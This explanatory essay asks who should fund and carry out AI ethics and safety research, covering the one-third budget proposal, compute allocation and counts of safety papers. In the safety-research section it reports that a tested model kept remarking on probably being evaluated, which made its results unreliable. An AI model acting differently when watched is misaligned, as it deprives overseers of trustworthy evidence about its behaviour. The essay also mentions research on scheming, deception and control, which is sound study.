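# Corporate and academic responsibility for ethical AI research, and whether industry efforts can be sufficient

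## What counts as ethics and safety research on AI, and who does it?

Ethics and safety research on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the harms and risks that AI systems create, how fairly the systems treat people, and how people can keep control of them. Companies that build AI do some of this research, and universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes do the rest, often on systems that the companies own. Since the mid-2010s, many researchers have argued that those who build and study AI should also fund and carry out this work. A common worry is that industry will never do enough unless someone outside the companies forces it to.

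The phrase "ethical AI research" has two meanings. It can mean research about the ethics of AI, such as a study of whether a hiring tool discriminates. It can also mean research on any AI topic that is conducted ethically, for example by protecting personal data or considering misuse before publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a checklist for ethical conduct, with questions about its code of ethics and the possible harms of a paper. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes the completed checklist and lists a "false sense of security" among the harms its method might cause. A paper on faster image compression could pass the same checklist without being about ethics. The debate over who should pay is about research on the ethics and safety of AI, and good conduct is only a minor part of it.

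### Responsible AI, safety and capability research

Responsible AI research examines the ethical, social and legal effects of AI, such as bias, loss of privacy, unaccountable decisions and damage to human rights. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) also counts asking whether AI is appropriate in a given setting. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, gives the example of checking whether a bank's credit-scoring model rejects or misjudges some groups of applicants more often than others.

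Safety research tries to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and to find and prevent dangerous behaviour or misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the technical side of the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. Safety research also includes working out how to test models that recognise tests. In one case the paper describes, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6. The model remarked so often on probably being in a test that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence of how the model would really behave.

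Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful or more useful. The standard example is training a larger model on more data so that it can solve harder programming problems.

Usage of these terms varies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses "responsible AI" for the whole field, and Stanford HAI lists safety as one of fourteen dimensions of responsible AI. Below, "ethics and safety research" refers to the whole field, and responsible AI research and safety research are its two parts.

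AI safety and AI ethics research grew out of different traditions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who feared that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control. They trace ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, with its attention to harms that people suffer now. Across 6,442 conference papers, they found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of distant catastrophe draws money and attention away from people already harmed by AI. Some on the engineering side complain that a call for "justice" is hard to turn into a change to a model.

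The line between ethics and safety research is partly a matter of choice, and that choice affects every count of papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) calls definitions "a design choice" and defines safety research narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. Under this definition, work on social bias in a language model usually counts as ethics, and work on the general reliability of ordinary models counts as neither. Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly, to include robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs.

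### A method that is hard to classify

Some work fits all three descriptions. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that all the leading AI laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method at OpenAI to GPT-3, a language model that often failed to do what users asked because it had learned to predict the next word of web text.

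The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the language model so that the reward model scored its answers highly.

Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. On tasks where it should have drawn only on a supplied text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, versus 41 percent for a comparison model. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

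Work on toxicity and bias belongs to responsible AI research, while getting a model to do what its user intends belongs to safety research. OpenAI's alignment team ran the project ("alignment" is the field's word for making a system's behaviour match human intentions). But a model that follows instructions is also a much better product. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about the method, which trains models to be helpful and suppresses behaviour, such as insults, that a company would want to avoid anyway. Later methods also serve both safety and product quality. The one in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can, whereas older training often taught it simply to refuse.

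In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far safety and capability overlap. They combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, and checked whether models with high scores also did well on safety tests. Among chat models, the capability score had a 79 percent correlation with results on MT-Bench, a common test of how well answers match human preferences. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at only about 68 percent on average. By that measure, a high "alignment" score mostly reflected a model's capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They would count work as safety research only if tests can distinguish its goals from general capability.

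Few counts of papers are that strict. Silva assigns each paper to one class by its main focus, and papers on alignment training make up 18 percent of the safety class. A sceptic could reasonably count much of that work as capability research.

### Who does the work

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have the models, including unreleased versions, the computing power (compute) needed to train, study and run them, and most of the specialists. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 70 percent of people with new doctorates in AI go into industry. Some flaws, such as toxic language, may appear only in large models, so a university team with a small model might never see them. But developers lack independence, because they study their own products and decide what to publish.

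Other companies buy models or build services on them. A bank or hospital can see how a system affects its customers or patients, which the developer often cannot, but it can rarely look inside the model.

Universities have lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, and their staff can pursue a question even when no product depends on the answer. They mainly lack compute and access to unreleased models. Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, whose researchers led the work on safetywashing, also have no product to defend. They can focus on a single problem, but they depend on donors for money and on developers for access to the newest models.

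Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea, are closest to legal power. A state, unlike the other groups, can order a company to hand over information or keep a product off the market. But an institute has that power only where a law grants it. Otherwise, it tests a company's unreleased models with the company's agreement.

These groups overlap. Kasirzadeh, for instance, lists affiliations with both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, and the contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* include staff of OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei alongside academics and officials. An author's employer is therefore at best a rough guide to independence. To serve as an independent check on a company, research needs funding, access and publication that the company does not control. A professor's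 research does not fully meet this standard if a developer funds it or can withdraw the access it depends on.

Developers also set rules for themselves in published safety frameworks, which state which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. A framework might name a danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, set a level of ability that counts as too much, and list the safeguards required before a model at that level goes on sale. According to Silva, companies' frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

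A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. Many safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments.

### How the demand arose

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The conference led to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), released on 11 January. The letter recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) recorded that more than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by that day, and thousands more signed later.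 The early signatories included the three founders of DeepMind and Microsoft's research director, so the call came from inside the industry as well as from outside critics.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the agenda behind the letter. It lists together topics that now belong to separate camps, from unemployment, privacy and the legal liability of self-driving cars to the control of machines more capable than people. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again.

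The letter did not say who should pay for the research it called for. A few days after its release, Elon Musk, one of the signatories, gave $10 million for grants to carry out that research, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's guests at a conference at Asilomar, California, tied this research to investment. The second of the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) holds that investment in AI should come with funding for research on keeping its use beneficial, including questions in computer science, economics, law, ethics and social studies. This is the plainest early statement of that idea, but it doesn't specify an amount, who should pay or who should check compliance.

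Companies, governments and professional bodies then published many sets of ethics principles, including Google's in 2018. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the ethics field settled around a cluster of principles, including fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Two specialist conferences for this research, AIES and FAccT, began in 2018. Critics increasingly accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they used ethics work to improve their image or avoid regulation without changing what they do.

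### What would count as enough

Neither the letter nor the Asilomar principle includes a way to tell whether an effort is sufficient, so later sections use three tests to judge this.

The test of amount is whether enough research is being done. Research can be measured in papers, staff, money or compute, and each measure can give a different answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that investment in capabilities still outpaces work on safety, but that gap alone does not show how much safety work would be enough.

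Ethics and safety research should also be judged by whether it covers the questions that matter, including those whose answers might be unwelcome. A company could publish hundreds of papers on a problem that also annoys its customers and none on whether it should sell the product.

Research must also affect decisions, meaning that a finding can delay a release, change a design or end a project. Abuse images of children show why this needs a separate test. The Singapore contributors consider the science on this problem comparatively mature, and they see the main obstacles as adoption, the lack of common standards and safeguards that users can remove. More papers would not solve the problems of adoption and standards.

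Ahmed and colleagues used a similar approach to study company research. They counted papers, compared the range of topics, and checked whether company patents cite the research. Their measures cover only what companies make public, so they would not include a finding that changed a product but was never disclosed.

Evidence that companies have not done enough so far supports criticism of their conduct, but it does not establish that they will never do enough on their own. That claim also needs a reason why the shortfall would persist without outside pressure, meaning anything beyond a company's own choice that pushes it to act, such as law, liability, auditors, customers, investors, staff, the press or public opinion.

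## Why would developers and universities owe this research?

Most people already think that factories and drug makers should find out how serious a danger they pose to others and try to reduce it. The moral argument about companies applies the same rule to AI developers, who create dangers when they build and release AI systems. Developers earn money from these systems, while some of the people at risk never use them. Some of the research also depends on models, data and compute that only the developers have. Universities sell few AI systems, so the argument that they owe this research rests mostly on other grounds.

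### The premises about companies

Ahmed and colleagues support the premise about creating risk with a comparison to carmakers, which they take from earlier work. Carmakers are liable for accidents caused by defects in their cars, so they test the cars before selling them. The comparison fits a credit-scoring model that wrongly rejects applicants, because the harm comes directly from a fault in the product. It fits less well when a criminal misuses a sound model or a system acts in a way its makers could not predict.

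Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not blame misuse on users alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends partly on which safeguards its developer installed and how well it tested them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls for regulators to hold developers accountable for harms that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Such a developer knows that something might go wrong, even if it does not know what. Both answers are convincing, but they make developers only partly responsible, since a hospital that buys a model and uses it carelessly is also responsible.

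The premise about profit is weaker. Bengio and colleagues worry that companies will collect the rewards of AI and leave society with the consequences, which most people would consider unfair. But a developer that loses money can create as much risk as a profitable one, and its losses would be an odd excuse. Customers also gain from AI. Profit is therefore better evidence of who can fairly pay than of who is responsible.

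How strong the premise about models and compute is depends on how much research needs the newest systems. Ahmed and colleagues point out that outsiders often struggle to reproduce or audit the largest models. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and he calls current models a gold mine of insight. If he is right, much of the most useful research is impossible without a frontier developer's help.

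Developers can provide that help without doing the research themselves. They have sole control of their models because they choose to keep it, so that control is a reason either to study the models or to open them to people who will. In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and by November 2026 the company had begun working with them.

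### The premises about universities

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, base the role of universities on their independence. Society has long given academics a privileged position, protected by tenure and academic freedom, and in return expects knowledge independent of political or commercial power. Chesterman and Loy, both at the National University of Singapore, think universities cannot compete with corporate laboratories in building frontier models. They recommend that universities instead evaluate and curate knowledge, and serve as an ethical counterweight to private interests.

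This is a good reason for universities to study AI critically. If the public protects professors so that they can publish unwelcome results, it can reasonably expect some of those results to be about a technology that affects nearly everyone. But universities' public mission also covers cancer, poverty and ancient history, and it does not establish how much of their effort should go to AI. The case for giving AI priority is that few other institutions can study it without a product to defend, although company funding can weaken this advantage.

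Universities have a more direct responsibility because they teach. Chesterman and Loy note that research keeps what professors teach up to date. Most new AI PhDs take jobs in industry, so if a department ignores ethics and safety research, many of its graduates will build systems without having learned to look for the harms they cause.

The premise about creating risk partly applies to universities too. Chesterman and Loy acknowledge that the language models behind today's AI may have been conceived in academic laboratories, and many academics still do capability research. A professor who publishes a method for making models more powerful adds slightly to the danger, even if a company turns the method into a product.

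### The argument from self-interest

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that companies would benefit from doing responsible AI research. One benefit is "absorptive capacity", a term from management studies for a firm's ability to recognise, understand and apply useful outside knowledge. A firm needs its own routines and staff who take part in research to develop this ability, which it cannot simply buy. There is also evidence that firms must actively participate in conferences to learn effectively from other researchers. A company with no fairness researchers might never notice an academic paper that describes a fault in its product.

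The other benefits are trust and recruitment. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that regulators and customers may trust a company more if it is visibly committed to responsible AI, and that skilled people increasingly consider ethics when they choose an employer. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and considers it a powerful counterweight to the commercial race to the bottom, which he also thinks is real.

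The evidence for these benefits is thin. Amodei describes his own company's strategy, and Ahmed and colleagues mostly say that firms "may" benefit. About two thirds of the AI research firms in their sample published no responsible AI research between 2010 and 2022, so either many firms overlooked an advantage or the advantage was small for them.

Self-interest gives a company a reason to do research that pays for itself, but rarely a reason to do research that might show it should withdraw its best-selling product. A moral duty would cover both kinds of research.

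### A third of the budget

The best-known attempt to say how much developers owe is a paper by 24 AI experts, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They released it in October 2023 and asked governments to act on the risks of AI, according to Time. In the final version, published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use.

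Part of the proposed research aims to make AI reliably safe: overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers, making them behave well in new situations, understanding their inner workings, and reducing bias while including the values of the many populations that AI affects. The rest would help people govern AI or limit the damage when safety fails. It includes testing for dangerous abilities, checking whether a model would use them, assessing risks to society and defending against misuse. Both responsible AI research and safety research would therefore count towards the one-third share.

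Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for such a large share. They believe preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early, because the possible harms include large-scale loss of life. They cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They also argue that developers can improve capabilities by training bigger models with more compute, whereas many safety problems need dedicated research and are unlikely to disappear as models improve. They describe a third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities.

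These are good reasons for spending much more, but they do not explain why the share should be one third. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate what it would cost to solve the problems on their list, so they cannot show that a fifth would be too little or a half too much. The comparison with capability spending is also loose, because safety would receive only half as much as capabilities if all of the remaining two thirds went to capabilities. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. A third may simply have been a figure that a large group of scientists could support.

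Other scientists soon adopted it. In a statement from a meeting in Oxford, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023) asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Hinton has since moved from budgets to compute. In June 2024, he wanted companies to use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He suggested "like a third" in a later interview, described in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. CBS News asked the AI companies he had discussed to say how much computing power they used for safety research, and none gave a number.

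Demanding a third of a budget is different from demanding a third of compute. A team of lawyers and sociologists could spend millions on salaries and use almost no compute. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is far below a third, but according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure its total safety effort.

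Some later proposals use other benchmarks. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), asks companies to commit to using a quarter of their compute for safety before their models score 205 points on an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post bases the quarter on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. This does tie the number to another dangerous industry, but a nuclear plant's safety costs pay mostly for equipment and procedures whose purpose engineers already understand, so they are a weak guide to how much research a poorly understood technology needs.

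An economic model gives some idea of what a third would cost. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a frontier developer that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Gan assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets:

speed of research ∝ √(capability share × total compute)

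Halving the capability share therefore slows research by only about 29 percent. If this developer gave safety a third of its research compute and took the difference from capability research, safety would rise from 5 to about 18 percent of all compute and capability research would fall from 50 to about 37 percent. By Gan's formula, research would then run about 14 percent slower. The result depends on the square-root assumption, but it suggests that a developer could more than triple its safety compute without coming close to halting progress.

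### Objections and replies

A government's duty to protect the public from AI would add to a developer's duty without replacing it, although some people think the job belongs to governments. *Affirmative safety (2024)* says that world leaders have a responsibility to manage the risks, and that the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 recognised developers' responsibility for the safety of their own systems. How much risk a society should accept is a public question, and company executives have no mandate to answer it. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build enough expertise to do all the research needed to measure the risk. They would have governments set the limits and developers show that their plans stay within them. They also address the one-third proposal to both public funders and companies.

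Another objection, from business, is that managers spend shareholders' money, and shareholders may prefer a better product or a larger profit to this research. Hinton told Fortune that, for the companies' owners, short-term profits drive research. He meant this as criticism, but a defender of shareholders could accept the description and see nothing wrong.

The better reply is that shareholders are entitled to what remains after a company has met its obligations to others. Few people would let a chemical company dump its waste in a river to increase its dividend. If developers owe the public research on the dangers they create, its cost is like the cost of disposing of waste safely, and shareholders' wishes cannot cancel the obligation. An easier reply, that safety research protects shareholders from lawsuits and failed products, covers only research that pays for itself. A company can also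 tell investors about its wider aims from the start. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a charter that commits the company to developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, although such a broad aim does not specify how much managers should spend. A practical problem remains, because a company that spends heavily may fall behind rivals that do not.

Critics who distrust AI companies argue that no company should study its own harms, because it has an obvious motive to ask easy questions and hide bad answers. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks (2024)*, scientists at an IDAIS meeting in Venice that year wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to fund research on verifying developers' safety claims, so that the research would be independent and credible.

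Yet it is better for a developer to test its own models with some bias than not to test them at all. Its staff work with a model before anyone else does, and they may be the only people able to stop a dangerous experiment in time. Bengio and colleagues propose using "safety cases", which are already common in aviation and medical devices. In a safety case, the company makes a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, using claims that evidence could disprove. Government experts and independent auditors then examine the argument, run their own tests, and judge whether the company's work is good enough.

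The last objection is that some safety research makes AI more powerful. A company could count work such as training with human feedback towards its duty while mainly improving its product. Amodei admits to a related tension, that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

One answer is to count capability research more strictly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish how they divide their compute and outside auditors to check the figures. They would count research as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify research perfectly. They would rather label some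 safety work as capability research by mistake than let capability research pass as something else. They would not count everything a company does as capability research, partly because they want companies to have compute left for improving safety.

These rules are meant to slow capability research, but they would also help measure what a company owes. A company would get no credit for valuable work with mixed effects, but this seems acceptable because it already has a commercial reason to do that work. The objection therefore affects which research counts towards the duty, not whether the duty exists.

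### Paying for research and doing it

A duty to pay for research is different from a duty to carry it out. A developer that creates a risk and profits from it has good reason to pay for research on that risk, but it could do so by funding other people's work. Because it controls its models, it also has a duty to study them or give others access. A university's independence and teaching are reasons for it to do the research, but it has little money to fund it. A developer could therefore owe the money and the access, while universities and nonprofits run the studies.

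The one-third proposal is compatible with this arrangement, because Bengio and colleagues ask companies to allocate money without insisting that the companies' own staff do the work. The Oxford statement from IDAIS partly divides the tasks by asking developers to spend a third of their research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit research in at least the same proportion.

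The distinction between doing research and paying for it also weakens some of the objections. A company's bias in studying its own harms is a reason for others to do the research, but it does not excuse the company from funding it. Objections based on shareholders' interests, by contrast, mainly concern whether the company should pay.

A company that pays for research still has influence if it can choose which researchers receive the money. A tax would remove that choice. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund safety research. A legal minimum for safety spending would also compel payment, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing its own researchers.

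A developer must also take the compute for safety research from some other use, and Gan's paper is mainly about that choice. If the compute comes from customers, they get less service now, but more capable models arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their service but wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research would eventually free for them. Which option is better for customers depends largely on how much of that freed compute they could use. Gan calculates that they lose less when the compute comes from capability research if they would end up with less than about 63.5 percent of the total. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent of a developer's compute, this holds regardless of the share customers would end up with. In one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending is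 for uses other than serving paying customers, and on those figures Gan finds that customers would lose less if the compute came from capability research.

In a scenario that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan finds that devoting extra compute to safety, mostly early on, would lower the chance to 51 percent. Customers would receive 11.5 percent fewer services during the period of rapid progress. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as forecasts.

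The best reason for not letting a company meet its whole duty by funding others' research is absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside research. If a university team discovers that a model gives dangerous medical advice to people who write in broken English, someone at the company has to understand the finding, reproduce it on the next, unreleased version, and persuade colleagues to fix the fault or delay the release. People who do similar research themselves are much more likely to manage this, so a developer needs some researchers of its own even if it funds others generously.

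## How much ethics and safety research is being done?

Most estimates of the amount of ethics and safety research come from counting papers, because papers are public and few outsiders can see a company's budget. At three leading machine learning conferences, the share of papers on safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in the data for 2026. Paper counts are a poor guide to cost, however, and miss research that companies don't publish. The most specific figure for resources is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026.

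### Papers across the whole field

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) describes an early count of AI safety research by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University. The group used a database of 260 million scholarly articles and counted those that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety. Its broad definition of safety included problems such as bias as well as threats to human survival.

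Safety accounted for 2 percent of AI research. It made up 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published from 2017 to 2021, or roughly 8,600 papers, compared with 1 percent of Chinese authors' papers. Worldwide, the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. The overall share of 2 percent is within the 1 to 3 percent range that Bengio and colleagues cited when they asked for a third of budgets to go to safety.

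People who want AI to advance faster could argue that 30,000 safety papers in five years is a lot for such a new technology. Semafor, which presents this argument, asks how many papers on car safety existed before the Model T. Thirty thousand papers is a large body of work but only a fiftieth of the field, and neither number indicates whether the papers address the most important problems. The Observatory's parent centre had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. These donations are no reason to reject the figures, but a low share does support the case for more safety funding.

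Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, were among the biggest contributors of safety papers. The data mostly predate ChatGPT, though, and Semafor observed that large technology companies began to publish less once chatbots could make money. A company that publishes fewer papers may be doing less research or only publishing less of it.

### Papers at the main conferences

A more recent and much narrower count, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers that the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes by title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class, which covers work on advanced models and on systems that do not behave as intended, contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent of the total.

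| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 data leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. The three conferences have had similar shares, so adding NeurIPS will probably not change the figure much.

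The conferences grew about 4.5-fold between 2019 and 2025, while the number of safety papers grew more than 80-fold. The biggest jump came in 2024. But the conferences accepted 5,630 more papers in 2025 than in 2023, and only 643 of the additional papers were about safety.

The language model classified papers from their abstracts and will have made some mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort the count of a small class. If it had wrongly labelled 1 percent of the other 53,466 papers as safety research, about 535 of the 2,328 safety papers would be errors. The 2019 figures suggest a lower error rate. The model labelled only nine papers as safety research that year, so it cannot have mislabelled more than about 0.3 percent of the rest. Errors at that rate could not produce the 8.3 percent share in 2026. However, recent papers may be easier to misjudge, because researchers have more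 reason to describe ordinary work as safety research now that the subject is popular. The team published its instructions to the classifier and the classifier's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check for this.

Four topics make up 73 percent of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, robustness against hostile inputs has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its faults, has 286. Robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

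Few papers study some of the most worrying dangers. Tests for dangerous capabilities account for 55 papers, and scheming and deception by models for 34. Control, the study of how to stay safe even if a model is working against its users, accounts for nine, and biological risk for three. These numbers probably understate the work, because each paper is counted under only one topic. A paper on an attack that extracts biological secrets from a model, for example, might be counted as red-teaming. Researchers may also have good reasons not to publish such an attack.

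Alignment training is another hard case to classify, because much of it also improves products. Excluding all 457 papers on it would lower safety's share over the whole period from 4.2 to about 3.4 percent. The rise since 2023 is much too large for this exclusion to reverse.

The team also searched the papers' full text for links to selected safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper had authors from more than one of these companies, the three would have contributed to only about a tenth of the total. The companies led fewer papers than they contributed to, with Google DeepMind leading 42, compared with 48 for MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, and 46 for Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The method favoured Mila over the companies, and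 the team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations.

Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to one of these organisations or funders, compared with 150 of the 954 papers that the team could search in 2026. Most of the recent growth therefore comes from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks the whole field should share the work, although some of these people may work at companies not on the team's list.

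The count excludes workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It is therefore a good measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, but not of the total amount of safety research.

### The companies' own publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of three frontier developers' own research that concerns safety, which is different from how much each company contributes to the field. It covers 59 OpenAI blog posts dating back to 2016, 86 Anthropic blog posts dating back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The study used a language model to estimate, from each title alone, how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results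 over time.

The share of research devoted to safety rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, a trend the author calls very robust. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A company that publishes ten safety posts out of 20 one year and ten out of 40 the next has halved its safety share without doing any less safety research. The author accepts that something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where the people behind products such as the programming tool Claude Code may have begun to publish more. The numbers are also small, with OpenAI averaging about six posts a year, so a single post can change its share for a year by about 17 percentage points.

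Comparing the companies is even harder, because a blog post on a company's front page is partly publicity, while adding a paper to an index may take little extra effort. The author thinks Google DeepMind's share is probably the closest of the three to how researchers actually divide their time. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the analysis is better evidence of what the companies want the public to notice.

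### Why the shares differ

The Georgetown and conference counts differ too much in the years they overlap to be combined into a trend, so they don't show that safety's share of AI research quadrupled from 2 to 8 percent. From 2019 to 2021, the three conferences accepted 66 safety papers out of 11,044, or 0.6 percent. For nearly the same years, the Georgetown researchers found a share of 5 percent for American authors, about eight times as high.

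Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Georgetown's broad definition of safety research could include a paper on racial bias in a hiring system, but the conference count would put that paper under ethics and fairness. It would put a paper on why a medical model gives unreliable answers under truthfulness and reliability. Classifying such papers separately lowers the share of safety research in the conference count.

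The two estimates also use different totals. One draws on a database of 260 million articles from journals in every discipline, including law and sociology. The other counts papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which are highly selective technical conferences, and excludes the specialist ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. The conference figure of 8.3 percent therefore covers only safety research in a narrow sense, and the share for ethics and safety research as a whole would be higher.

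The conference count is the most useful of these studies for tracking change over time, because it uses the same definition and conferences each year. The Georgetown count gives a better idea of the whole field but is several years out of date. All of them count a small variation on a known attack as one publication, the same as a discovery that changes how every company trains its models.

### Compute

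Papers take very different amounts of resources to produce, so some researchers and companies measure research by compute instead. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the publication came days after Amodei called on developers to slow down together, and that Anthropic explained its methods so that other companies could use them.

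Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify. Chips are physical objects that run identifiable jobs, while a researcher's attention leaves no such record. Anthropic estimates that safety used 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. Gan's hypothetical developer devotes 9 percent of its research compute to safety.

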